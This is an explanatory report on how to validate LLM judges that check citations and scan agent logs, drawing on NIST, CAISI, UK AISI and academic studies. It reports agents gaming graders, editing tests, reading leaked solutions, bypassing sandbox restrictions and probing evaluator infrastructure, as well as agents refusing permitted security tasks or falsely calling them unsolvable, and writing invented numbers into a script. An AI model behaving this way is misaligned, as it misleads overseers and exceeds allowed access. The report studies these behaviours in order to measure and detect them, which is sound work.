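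Leaving out citations can raise the pass rate. Suppose a report has 40 factual sentences, 30 of which have one citation each, and 27 of those citations pass, for a pass rate of 90%. If the agent deletes the three failing footnotes but keeps the sentences, the pass rate rises to 100%, although still only 27 of the 40 sentences, or 67.5%, are supported. An evaluator should publish the pass rate alongside the share of factual sentences that have a citation. That requires deciding which sentences are factual, and a judge can get that wrong too.

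The prototype isn't designed to check an agent's actions. If an agent reports that it has emailed a supplier, reference documents can't confirm that the message went out, so checking this takes an environment monitor. NIST introduces the project by pointing to agents that act autonomously and use tools, but the prototype tests whether sources support what such agents write, which is a much smaller problem. Solving it is still useful because people often act on a report without opening its sources.

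### Whether the agent corrects itself

Accounts of the prototype differ on whether the agent rewrites its text after a bad verdict. According to Buccigrossi, the framework already tells the agent about a low sufficiency score, and the agent can rewrite the passage before the user sees it. NIST's slides, however, list such rewriting as future work. The code's official record mentions only that the probes run after each section and that the software stores their results. Most likely, the March release produces the feedback, but the writing agent does not yet act on it.

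The difference matters for anyone who wants to rely on the scores. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes an unsupported sentence with probability q, and that the agent keeps rewording the sentence without finding any support for it. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 10% and five versions, this comes to about 41%. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a judge that rejects one wording will often reject a similar one. The agent may also fix the sentence properly, which is the purpose of the feedback. But a loop that stops as soon as the judge passes a version selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for better writing.

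NIST also lists measuring how correction affects accuracy and grounding as future work. A fair experiment would give one group of agents the judges' feedback and another group the same extra time and computing but no feedback. People who did not know which reports came from which group could then check the citations.

### Missing accuracy figures

NIST has not published accuracy figures for the three probes. The project page, the slides and the code record give no figures for precision, recall or rate of agreement with human readers. The official code record lists two later versions, both dated the same as the first and described only as metadata updates. Smaller changes in the code repository might not appear in that record.

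NIST's later public work on agents has been on other topics. NIST's *The Development of an AI Agent Enrichment Workflow* (2026) announced a webinar on 17 September about an agent that adds information to the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, but did not mention the probes. The laboratory's AI programme page, updated on 30 September, lists that webinar and a draft framework for evaluating AI systems, but no probe results.

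Without error rates, nobody can convert a pass rate into the share of citations that are sound. Let s be the share of citations that the sources really support. Let f be the share of sound citations that the judge wrongly fails, and m the share of unsound ones that it wrongly passes. The observed pass rate is then

P = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m, which gives s = (P − m) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of the citations in a report. If it wrongly fails 5% of sound citations (f) and wrongly passes 30% of unsound ones (m), about 92% of the citations are sound. If f is only 1% but m is 60%, about 77% are sound. These hypothetical judges show why an evaluator needs m as well as f. A lenient judge produces few complaints and can look accurate to the people who use it.

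In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) evaluate a related method that uses documents to generate multiple-choice and open-ended test questions, and they examine how well models answer them. Their results concern the generated tests, so they don't measure how accurately a judge checks citations.

The closest thing to a validation of the probes is a student project that Majurski supervised in the summer of 2026. In NIST's *2026 SURF Colloquium* (2026), a book of abstracts from its summer research programme, Sophia Lin describes a framework for testing open-weight judges. One test measures whether a judge can check a claim against a source, point to the supporting words, and abstain when the source has no answer. Another measures whether it can split a sentence into separate claims and weigh major and minor unsupported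 details as human annotators do. Splitting sentences matters for NIST's probes because one footnote often follows a sentence that makes several claims.

Lin also alters source documents to test whether a judge relies on the text or its own memory. For example, if an evaluator changes a bridge's opening year in the source from 1932 to 1942, a judge that reads the source should reject a sentence with the old year, but one that relies on memory may still accept it. Other tests change the material's formatting, order or length, or give the judge an incorrect reference answer that looks authoritative. Lin then compares the judge's ratings of summaries with those of experts, and compares the chosen model with weaker and stronger ones. The comparison between models is relevant to whether smaller models can support large research agents, a question in NIST's plans. The abstract describes these tests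 but gives no results.

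## Tests of judges against human labels

NIST has not published error rates for its judges, but other researchers have measured how often similar judges are right. They compare the judge's verdicts on a sample of claims with labels assigned by people.

### A judge that misses half the errors

TASCopilot is an assistant for scientists who use a neutron instrument at the NIST Center for Neutron Research. A language model reads papers about earlier experiments and stores facts from them, each with a passage that should support it. Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *TASCopilot*, then asked the same model, in a separate pass, whether each stored passage supports the stored value. Two of the researchers reviewed 334 of the facts by hand. In 41 cases the value was right but the citation was faulty. The other 293 divide as follows:

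| | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found an error | 32 | 37 | 69 |
| Reviewers found the fact correct | 30 | 194 | 224 |

The judge flagged 32 of the 69 wrong facts, a recall of 46%. It also flagged 30 of the other 224 facts, a false positive rate of 13%, so its precision was 32 out of 62, or 52%. Someone who reads only the flagged facts has 62 to check instead of 293. A pass is only weak evidence that a fact is right, because 16% of the facts the judge passed were wrong, compared with 24% of all 293. Jacobson and colleagues call the judge "a triage aid and not a verdict".

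Some of the misses may come from the question given to the judge rather than from the model. A passage can contain the stored value even when the extractor has filed it under the wrong heading, and a judge that checks only whether the passage supports the value might reasonably pass it.

The precision also depends on how common errors are. Reviewers had looked first at facts with suspicious citations, so errors were probably overrepresented. After the team improved the extraction prompt, a random sample of 59 new facts contained only 2 such errors. If the judge's recall and false positive rate stayed the same on the new facts, only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

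### What an accuracy figure means

The TASCopilot judge agreed with the reviewers on 226 of the 293 facts, or 77%. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 224, or 76%.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a program to look up each citation in databases and a judge with web access to re-examine those the databases could not confirm. The study's preregistered rules required at least 90% agreement with hand labels before the judge could be used at scale. Agreement was 96% on 50 citations, but 88% of those citations were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The difference is four citations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

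Naboulsi then labelled 150 more citations without seeing any verdicts, using a sample drawn to include more fabrications. Of these citations, 73 were fabricated. After weighting, the system's accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". This accuracy is lower than in the earlier test, but it is better evidence because this time the gap over always answering "real" is far too large to be chance. The system found 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of its "fabricated" verdicts were right. Naboulsi labelled every citation alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

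Let π be the share of unsound citations, R the judge's recall and F its false positive rate. Then

accuracy = πR + (1 − π)(1 − F)

A judge's accuracy can't be interpreted without the class balance, the proportion of sound and unsound cases in the sample. If 5% of citations are unsound, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones is 89.5% accurate. A judge that passes every citation is 95% accurate, even though it catches none of the unsound ones.

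*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that an answer relies on a legal clause no longer in force. It scores each judge by its catch rate minus its false alarm rate on matched correct answers (R − F), so a judge that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The TASCopilot judge would score 33 points. The same quantity, written 1 − f − m, is the denominator in the formula that converts NIST's pass rates into shares of sound citations. At 33 points, a one-point error in the measured pass rate becomes a three-point error in the corrected share.

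Evaluators sometimes balance a sample by the judge's own verdicts, which can make recall look too high. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that audits claims in legal answers. Two law-trained annotators labelled 37 claims from each of its verdict classes without seeing the verdicts, and on this sample the tool had 80% precision and 88% recall. If a tool flags 100 of 1,000 claims, 80 of them correctly, and passes 90 other claims that are wrong, it catches 80 of the 170 wrong claims, a recall of 47%. But a sample of 50 flagged and 50 passed claims would contain about 40 wrong claims that it caught and 5 that it missed, which would suggest a recall of 89%. GANDR's recall on ordinary answers could also be well below 88%, unless most of the claims it audits are bad.

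### Lenient judges and strict ones

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports, along with their citations. When asked if a claim had full support, a judge gave the same answer as the researchers in 69% of cases. For individual citations, the two agreed in 75%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had not considered fully supported. Some of the disagreement came from one system's claims, which the researchers often found confusing. Without them, agreement rose to 75% for claims and 81% for citations.

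Naboulsi's judge was too strict instead. It was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a citation real, but in only 48 of its 60 "fabricated" verdicts. The two tasks probably lead to different mistakes. A judge that has to find a work on the web may take a failed search as proof that the work doesn't exist, while a judge that already has a passage on the right topic may be too quick to conclude that it supports the claim. Evaluators therefore can't assume that judges are generally lenient.

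A judge's strictness can also change during a single run. Naboulsi's judge gave 31,980 verdicts. Over the first 16,500, it called 37% of the citations fabricated. Over the next 7,500, the share of verdicts with no recorded checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share of "fabricated" verdicts rose to 49%. The judge later went back to checking as often as before, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed at about 50%. The mix of citations had hardly changed, and Naboulsi could not establish the cause. Validating the judge at the start of the run would not have revealed the change.

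Accuracy also depends on how much of the source the judge reads. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a claim checker for research reports. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.6. When the checker worked only from retrieved passages, the score fell to 87.3 and the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims. The checker also covers some claims that have no footnote, which a probe that starts from footnotes would skip. It identifies the earlier sentences a claim depends on and checks the claim against their citations.

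### Panels of judges

Several judges may correct each other's mistakes if their errors are independent. If three such judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three accept it with probability p₁p₂p₃, which is usually small.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small open-weight models as judges of short factual claims, which were made false by changing a number or a name in a true claim. Without any source text, the judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a false number, about 3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For false names, they unanimously accepted 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate. These figures exclude false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, also failed to reject. A rule that calls in a person only when the judges disagree would miss all of these errors.

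When the same judges were given a trusted reference text with each claim, they no longer unanimously accepted any of these false claims. This was an easy test, since the reference directly contradicted the altered number or name. Zhou and Lin therefore also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims, giving them the abstracts of the relevant papers. The number of false claims that the judges accepted unanimously fell from 10 to 0, although they still tended to err on the same claims.

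Larger models did not solve the problem, and giving the judges the source text helped far more. Without sources, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims. By majority vote it accepted 44, but only 2 when it had the abstracts.

The reference text has to contain the relevant evidence, though. Zhou and Lin also tried a simple keyword search, which found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false claims. With those search results, the small panel accepted only about 2% of the false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell from 60% to about 30%. References can also do harm when the error lies within the claim itself. The majority vote accepted about 14% of self-contradictory claims with references and about 1% without.

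NIST's probes always give the judge the cited passage, so the relevant results are those from tests with references. Those tests used short claims with a yes-or-no answer, however, and judging completeness or sufficiency is harder.

### When judge and agent share a model

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even from different companies. When a model graded others using its own answers as the answer key, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.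 Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares self-judging with outside judging. A model rewrote answers with and without a user's feedback, and a judge was correct if it chose the version written with feedback as the better one. For rewrites by the small model Qwen3-8B, Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 80.8% of cases and Qwen3-8B itself in 67.6%. This 13-point gap reflects both the errors that Qwen3-8B shares as writer and judge and its lower ability. For rewrites by a larger model, Gemini scored 54.6% and the model itself 54.4%, so the outside judge had no real advantage, perhaps because strong models overlook the same things.

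Choosing a judge from another company is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Giving the judge the source text probably helps more, because it then doesn't have to rely on memory. Even so, a model may misread a passage the same way twice. TASCopilot used the same model as extractor and judge, and the judge missed more than half of the errors even though it had the passage. Jacobson and colleagues report no second model for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from misreading the passage the same way twice.

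### Judges in audits of deep research systems

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, used a judge to audit public search and deep research systems. They split each answer into statements and built two tables with a row for each statement i and a column for each source j. In the first, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the second, Sᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the source supports the statement. Two of the audit's eight measures are

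citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ / Σ Sᵢⱼ

An answer with 7 citations, 4 of them supported, has an accuracy of 4/7. If there are 10 pairs in which a source supports a statement, the answer's thoroughness is 4/10. A third measure is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. The other five measures cover problems such as one-sided answers and sources that no statement cites.

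The audit used 303 questions. It dates from August 2025, and the products have changed since then. GPT-5's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79%, and 12.5% of its statements were unsupported. The corresponding figures were 72% and 74.6% for You.com's mode, and 58% and 97.5% for Perplexity's. On debate questions, every deep research system the audit tested gave one-sided answers more than half the time.

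The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge. Its verdicts on 100 support checks correlated at 0.62 with human labels, and the researchers then ran about 80,000 more checks. If half the pairs were supported and the judge erred equally often in both directions, that correlation would mean about 19% of its verdicts were wrong. A judge with that error rate can't reliably distinguish 79% from 72%.

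The gap between 12.5% and 97.5% looks safer to rely on, but the Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and 6 citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% means that three or four citations per answer supported their statements. Yet only about 7 statements per answer counted as relevant, and 2.5% of those had support. Both results can be true only if nearly all the supporting citations belonged to statements that the judge classed as irrelevant.

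*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces citation errors to the agent that introduced them. The method first compares a sentence in the final report with the notes the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator distorted the notes or lost a necessary citation, the method attributes the error to it. Otherwise the method moves back to the agent that wrote the note and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches the original document.

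In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, this method assigned 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher agents. In a separate sample of each agent's sentences, however, the researchers made mistakes in 70.8% and the orchestrator in 30.9%. One reason for the difference is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. The search also begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first error, so a sentence that both agents got wrong counts only against the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator might therefore remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors.

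Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.6%. This fits the diagnosis, but the standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

People labelled 50 sentences to validate the method, and it matched their final labels in 76% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.62. It is

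κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A judge that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of zero, however unbalanced the sample. Two people labelling the same sentences reached 0.71, so the method came fairly close to human agreement, but about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong by their standard.

### Who checks the judge?

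A judge that checks an agent also needs checking. If a second model does this, it needs a check too, and so on. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that grade other models' judgments, concludes that adding layers of judges has limited value because the models share biases and mostly test whether a judgment is consistent, not whether it is true.

For some questions, a simple program can replace the judge. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for each claim an agent makes. For a citation, the record holds the quoted words and a hash of the source, so that anyone can later fetch the source, confirm that it hasn't changed and repeat the check with the same result. TASCopilot has a similar program that searches the paper for each quotation. It flagged 36 of the labelled facts, and reviewers had rejected 30 of those, a precision of 83% compared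 with the judge's 52%. But the program can only check that the quoted words are in the paper, so a judge or a person still has to decide whether they support the claim.

The best reply to the objection on that remaining question is to compare the judge with human labels that nobody used to design or tune it. This gives an estimate of the judge's error rates, which an evaluator needs. It works best when the question is narrow enough for people to agree on the answer. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) has a judge decide whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report represents it faithfully and whether it applies. The judge's labels agreed with an expert's with a kappa of 0.82.

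Dividing a broad question into many small ones isn't enough to bring judges' scores closer to experts' scores, however. When Han and colleagues had judges score the overall quality of reports, the correlation with experts' scores was 0.64. It was 0.62 with a detailed rubric, and rose to 0.75 only after experts had also written down what a good report on each topic should contain. The correlation between two experts' scores was 0.81.

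A judge's error rates on one kind of material may not hold for another. In a pilot by Kadaboina, the false positive rate of the same panel of model reviewers differed by about 40 percentage points between two collections of programming problems. The quality of the reference solutions may explain this, or the prompts may have suited one collection better. Either way, an evaluator needs labels from the material that the judge will check.

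Collecting enough of these labels takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 5% of citations are unsound, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 unsound ones. A judge that catches 8 of them has an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side requires about 60 unsound citations, which means a random sample of about 1,200. An evaluator can label fewer by oversampling suspicious citations and weighting the results, as Naboulsi did. Some of the labels should come from late in the run, in case the judge has changed.

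## Studies of agent logs: how scanners are built and what they found

A log scanner takes more work to build and check than a citation judge, which compares one sentence with one passage. The scanner may have to read hundreds of steps and decide whether the agent did a certain thing in any of them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a procedure that draws on the practice of UK AISI, CAISI and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

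### Building a scanner in seven steps

The steps are to define the purpose, prepare the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, develop the scanner, validate it and use the results. Dubois and colleagues illustrate them with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from security competitions. In each task, the agent must break into a system or analyse files to find a secret string. Scores were lower than the researchers expected, so they wanted to know whether the test had worked properly.

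The researchers first recorded that the agents had a command line, Python, and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and that their instructions presented the tasks as cybersecurity work without mentioning an evaluation. They then removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 logs from four models. This is a sensible way to get comparable data, but it could hide a problem if the agents' own actions caused some runs to end early.

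Next, they read logs. Nobody can read them all, so Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that are likely to be informative, such as passes with suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and hard tasks solved by a model that fails easy ones. In the Cybench logs, some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous", and others had stopped halfway. The researchers could now ask how often agents refused, which is a narrower question than why scores were low.

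Their first scanner searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words. The researchers therefore had a judge read each whole log and choose one of four categories:

- *no refusal*: the agent tries in earnest
- *partial refusal*: it objects but makes real progress
- *indirect refusal*: it avoids the task without saying so
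- *critical refusal*: it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

The judge needs the whole log because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the judge sometimes started solving the security task itself instead of classifying the log, so the researchers rewrote its prompt.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 logs. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category in 99.0% of cases. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model these figures describe. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable or the container was faulty. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal.

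A nearly perfect score had not revealed the gap in the definition, because agreement with human labels shows only that a judge applies a definition as the labeller does. The definition can still be too narrow or too broad. The revised definition may be too broad, since it would count an agent that correctly reports a broken container as refusing. The 400 logs also can't give an unbiased test of the revised rubric, because they were used to revise it.

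The results can then serve different purposes. An evaluator might rerun the tasks that agents refused, or test whether refusals predict failure.

### Fixed patterns and judgements

Dubois and colleagues also provide a scanner for missing software. It uses a fixed text pattern and no language model.

| | Missing-software scanner | Refusal scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Tool results only | Every message in the log |
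| Method | Looks for the phrase "command not found" | A judge applies a written rubric |
| Output | The missing command and the message number | Refusal or not, the category, and an explanation that cites messages |
| Likely errors | Flags a document that happens to contain the phrase; misses differently worded errors | Misreads the agent's intention; overlooks a passage in a long log |

In an example output, the scanner reports that the command `nmap` was missing in message 12 and `sqlmap` in message 18. A pattern works here because the command line produces the same phrase whichever model is running, whereas the wording of refusals varies between models. A match doesn't show whether the missing command mattered, because the agent may have installed it one step later.

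A judge's errors depend heavily on its instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) describes starting with judges that were deliberately set to flag too much, such as every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People then sorted the flags and narrowed the rubric.

CAISI's judge models had trouble determining from a log whether the agent had passed, so the staff added the result to the input. They also added the intended solution, because designers of security tasks hide the secret string in many different places and the models had been mistaking legitimate routes to it for cheating. This made the models much more reliable. Several models judged each log independently, and where their verdicts differed, the staff looked for an unclear rule in the rubric.

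Sometimes the unclear rule was in the agent's own instructions. For tasks based on known software flaws, CAISI had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about the flaw, although it considered it fair to download the program's source code. The new instructions allow the download and forbid looking up detailed analyses or attack code. This change also reduced the judges' false positives.

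Dubois and colleagues recommend that the judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and cite the relevant messages, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the log. They suggest splitting long logs into pieces, since models tend to overlook material in the middle. An evaluator who switches to another judge model has to validate the scanner again. Nobody has yet established how quickly reliability falls as logs get longer, or how many labelled logs are enough.

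To measure how many cases a scanner misses, someone has to read logs it did not flag, and ruling out a rare behaviour takes a lot of reading even if the scanner is good. If a share p of the unflagged logs contain the behaviour, the chance of finding no case in n of them chosen at random is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After someone reads 300 of these logs without finding a case, up to about 1% of the unflagged logs could still contain the behaviour, or 100 out of 10,000.

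### Relating flags to outcomes

Once the labels are reliable, Kirgis and colleagues first compute *prevalence by outcome*, the share of passed runs and the share of failed runs that a scanner flags. If nearly all cheating occurs in runs that fail anyway, it barely inflates the score. If a scanner for a cause of failure flags successful runs more often than failed ones, the rubric may be faulty, or something else may be determining the outcome.

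To estimate how much a behaviour changes the chance of success, they compute the *risk ratio*:

RR = P(success | flag) / P(success | no flag)

A ratio of 2 means that runs with the behaviour succeed twice as often as runs without it, which can happen even if the behaviour doesn't help. Suppose a strong model succeeds in 80% of its runs and a weak model in 20%, whether or not they check their work. Each does 100 runs, and the strong model checks its work in 80 of them and the weak model in 20. Across both models, 68% of the runs with checking succeed, compared with 32% of the runs without it, a ratio of about 2.1.

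| | Runs with checking | Successes | Runs without checking | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Weak model | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Together | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

The risk ratio for all runs is 68/32, or about 2.1, although checking makes no difference for either model. The ratio is high only because the better model checks more often. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend regression models that account for differences between models, tasks and benchmarks. Even then, they advise against causal claims without an experiment, because a regression can adjust only for differences that the evaluator has recorded.

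### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, applied these methods to a large collection of logs. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. A common harness recorded every model call and ran the evaluations on hundreds of machines in parallel, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

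In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not raise accuracy. On a web benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold differed in accuracy by only two percentage points, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. Scaffolds designed for a benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons on two benchmarks. The researchers could afford only one run of most combinations, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

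GPT-5 judged the logs, checking for behaviours such as recovering from an error and verifying a result. The main sample was 1,634 logs from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results).

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Success with flag | Success without flag | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Recovery | 75.6% | 51.6% | 1.47 |
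| AssistantBench | Verification | 76.7% | 55.3% | 1.39 |
| SciCode | Recovery | 48.3% | 31.4% | 1.54 |
| SciCode | Verification | 50.2% | 26.9% | 1.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Recovery | 28.8% | 9.7% | 2.97 |
| CORE-Bench | Verification | 30.0% | 26.5% | 1.13 |

All six ratios are above 1, partly because of how the rubrics define the behaviors. On SciCode, an agent counts as verifying its work only if it writes a test and its code passes. Correct code is more likely to pass, so some of the association probably exists because correct code earns the flag, not because verification improves the code. On CORE-Bench, recovery means the agent failed to find a file and then found it. Runs without this flag include some in which the agent never found the file, and those had little chance of success.

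The figures for causes of failure need the same care. On AssistantBench, the judge found an environmental barrier, such as a crashed browser, in 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. But the rubric flags only runs that end without a final answer, which are very unlikely to succeed. On SciCode, 97.7% of failed runs and 100% of successful ones contained a tool error, so having a tool error can't explain why some runs failed and others succeeded.

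Kapoor and colleagues checked some of the judge's flags by hand. The judge was right on 87% of 49 flags for one rubric, 94% of 36 for another and 100% of 31 for a third. Most of the other rubrics had no such check. They did not measure recall, because finding misses in logs this long is much harder than checking flags. They also say they can't tell whether fixing an observed error would have led to success or just to the next error. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and continue the run from there, which they could not afford.

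Individual cases are stronger evidence because a reader can check them in the log. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents came across the benchmark's answers online, though some did not use them. On CORE-Bench, o4-mini looked up an axis label in the code instead of running the code to produce the figure. After repeated errors, DeepSeek V3 wrote invented numbers into a script. In an airline task, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. The benchmark counted that as one failure, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

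The scanner also exposed an error in the official scaffold for the airline benchmark. Some of the worked examples that the scaffold gave agents were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold when they found the error, and they excluded the results.

### CAISI's search for inflated scores

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of its search through old logs for cheating. In the overview, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. They divide it into *solution contamination*, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

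| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The Cybench figure comes from agents that found the secret string or a walkthrough online. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Four cases are too few to show that GPT-5 cheats more readily than o3, especially since the number of attempts per task varied between models. The four successes were not valid measurements of hacking skill, but the agents broke no stated rule, because CAISI had not told them that looking up solutions was forbidden.

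SWE-bench Verified consists of about 500 tasks in which agents must fix real bugs in software projects. In five of 498 tasks, o4-mini passed by fitting its code to the tests, for example by adding special treatment for the tested cases. CAISI found no such case for the four other models it lists. If the logs come only from these five models, the 0.2% in the table is 5 of 2,490, an average that obscures o4-mini's own rate of 1%. In two other tasks, o3 read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

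The rate was much higher on CVE-Bench, where agents attack a server through a known flaw, because particular tasks had loopholes. Several models found the same loopholes, including one that let them crash the server with a flood of data. This suggests that the design of the tasks strongly affected the rate.

Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI lists tried to guess a secret string on Cybench at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none ever guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited the test files, o4-mini most often, but this didn't help them because the harness restores the files before grading. None of these attempts inflated a score, but they still matter for predicting what an agent would do where nobody restores the files.

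CAISI responded by running its coding tests offline and limiting internet access in security tests to software installation and a list of approved sites.

### Behaviour that no scanner looks for

CAISI describes its figures as detections by its current tool, which it warns may have missed cases. A scanner misses some cases because the judge makes errors, and others because nobody thought to define the behaviour. Labelled examples can measure only the judge's errors. Other users of SWE-bench Verified had already reported that agents read later code in a project's version history, so CAISI searched for this behaviour. It found that Opus 4 had looked at later changes, but never at the official fix for its task.

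A judge with a broad criterion, such as flagging every success that departs from the intended solution, can find cheats that nobody has described before. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category to the rubric for the same reason. But the judge still needs the relevant facts. If a scaffold leaks test questions and the judge does not know which questions are in the test, the run may look ordinary.

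Comparing logs from different evaluators can also reveal problems. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published logs that those evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had no clear rule on this. A scanner run on only one evaluator's logs would not flag either setup as unusual.

### The UK study of July 2026

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines how often agents try to cheat, whether or not they succeed. The agents had to find secret strings in simulated computer systems, within a stated scope and a set of rules. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or breaks a rule. Hamin and Edelman instead define cheating by whether the result is still a valid measurement, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. Neither definition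 requires an intention to deceive, and no prompt encouraged the models to cheat.

All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The rates in the table come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the number of runs, 475 for each model, comes from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder also reports the count for GPT-5.4, 67 runs. The other counts are calculated from the rates.

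| Model | Runs with an attempt | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points, so the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be chance. The differences among the three OpenAI models, and between the two Anthropic models, could be chance. UK AISI sees no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and concludes that the details of training matter a lot. But five models from two companies are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

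Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The OpenAI models mostly searched the web or attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often bypassed the sandbox's restrictions. On a task that a configuration error had made unsolvable, one model tried to get into UK AISI's infrastructure from an outside service and triggered a security alert.

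A judge read each agent's reasoning and actions to find the attempts, and labelled both single actions and whole runs. UK AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cheating that people had identified to estimate how much it missed. Because the judge may miss some attempts, UK AISI calls the rates lower bounds.

That description is right only if false positives are rare. As with NIST's pass rates, the true rate depends on both of the judge's error rates. The judge flagged 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs. If recall is 80% and there are no false positives, the true rate is 17.6%. If recall is the same but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, the true rate is 12.1%, so 14.1% is an overestimate. UK AISI doesn't give a number for either error rate. The test on known cases may also overstate the judge's recall, since people are more likely to have found the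 obvious ones.

The judge may not be equally good at catching each model. UK AISI did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 often wrote none, so the judge had less evidence for these models. This alone could explain small differences between models.

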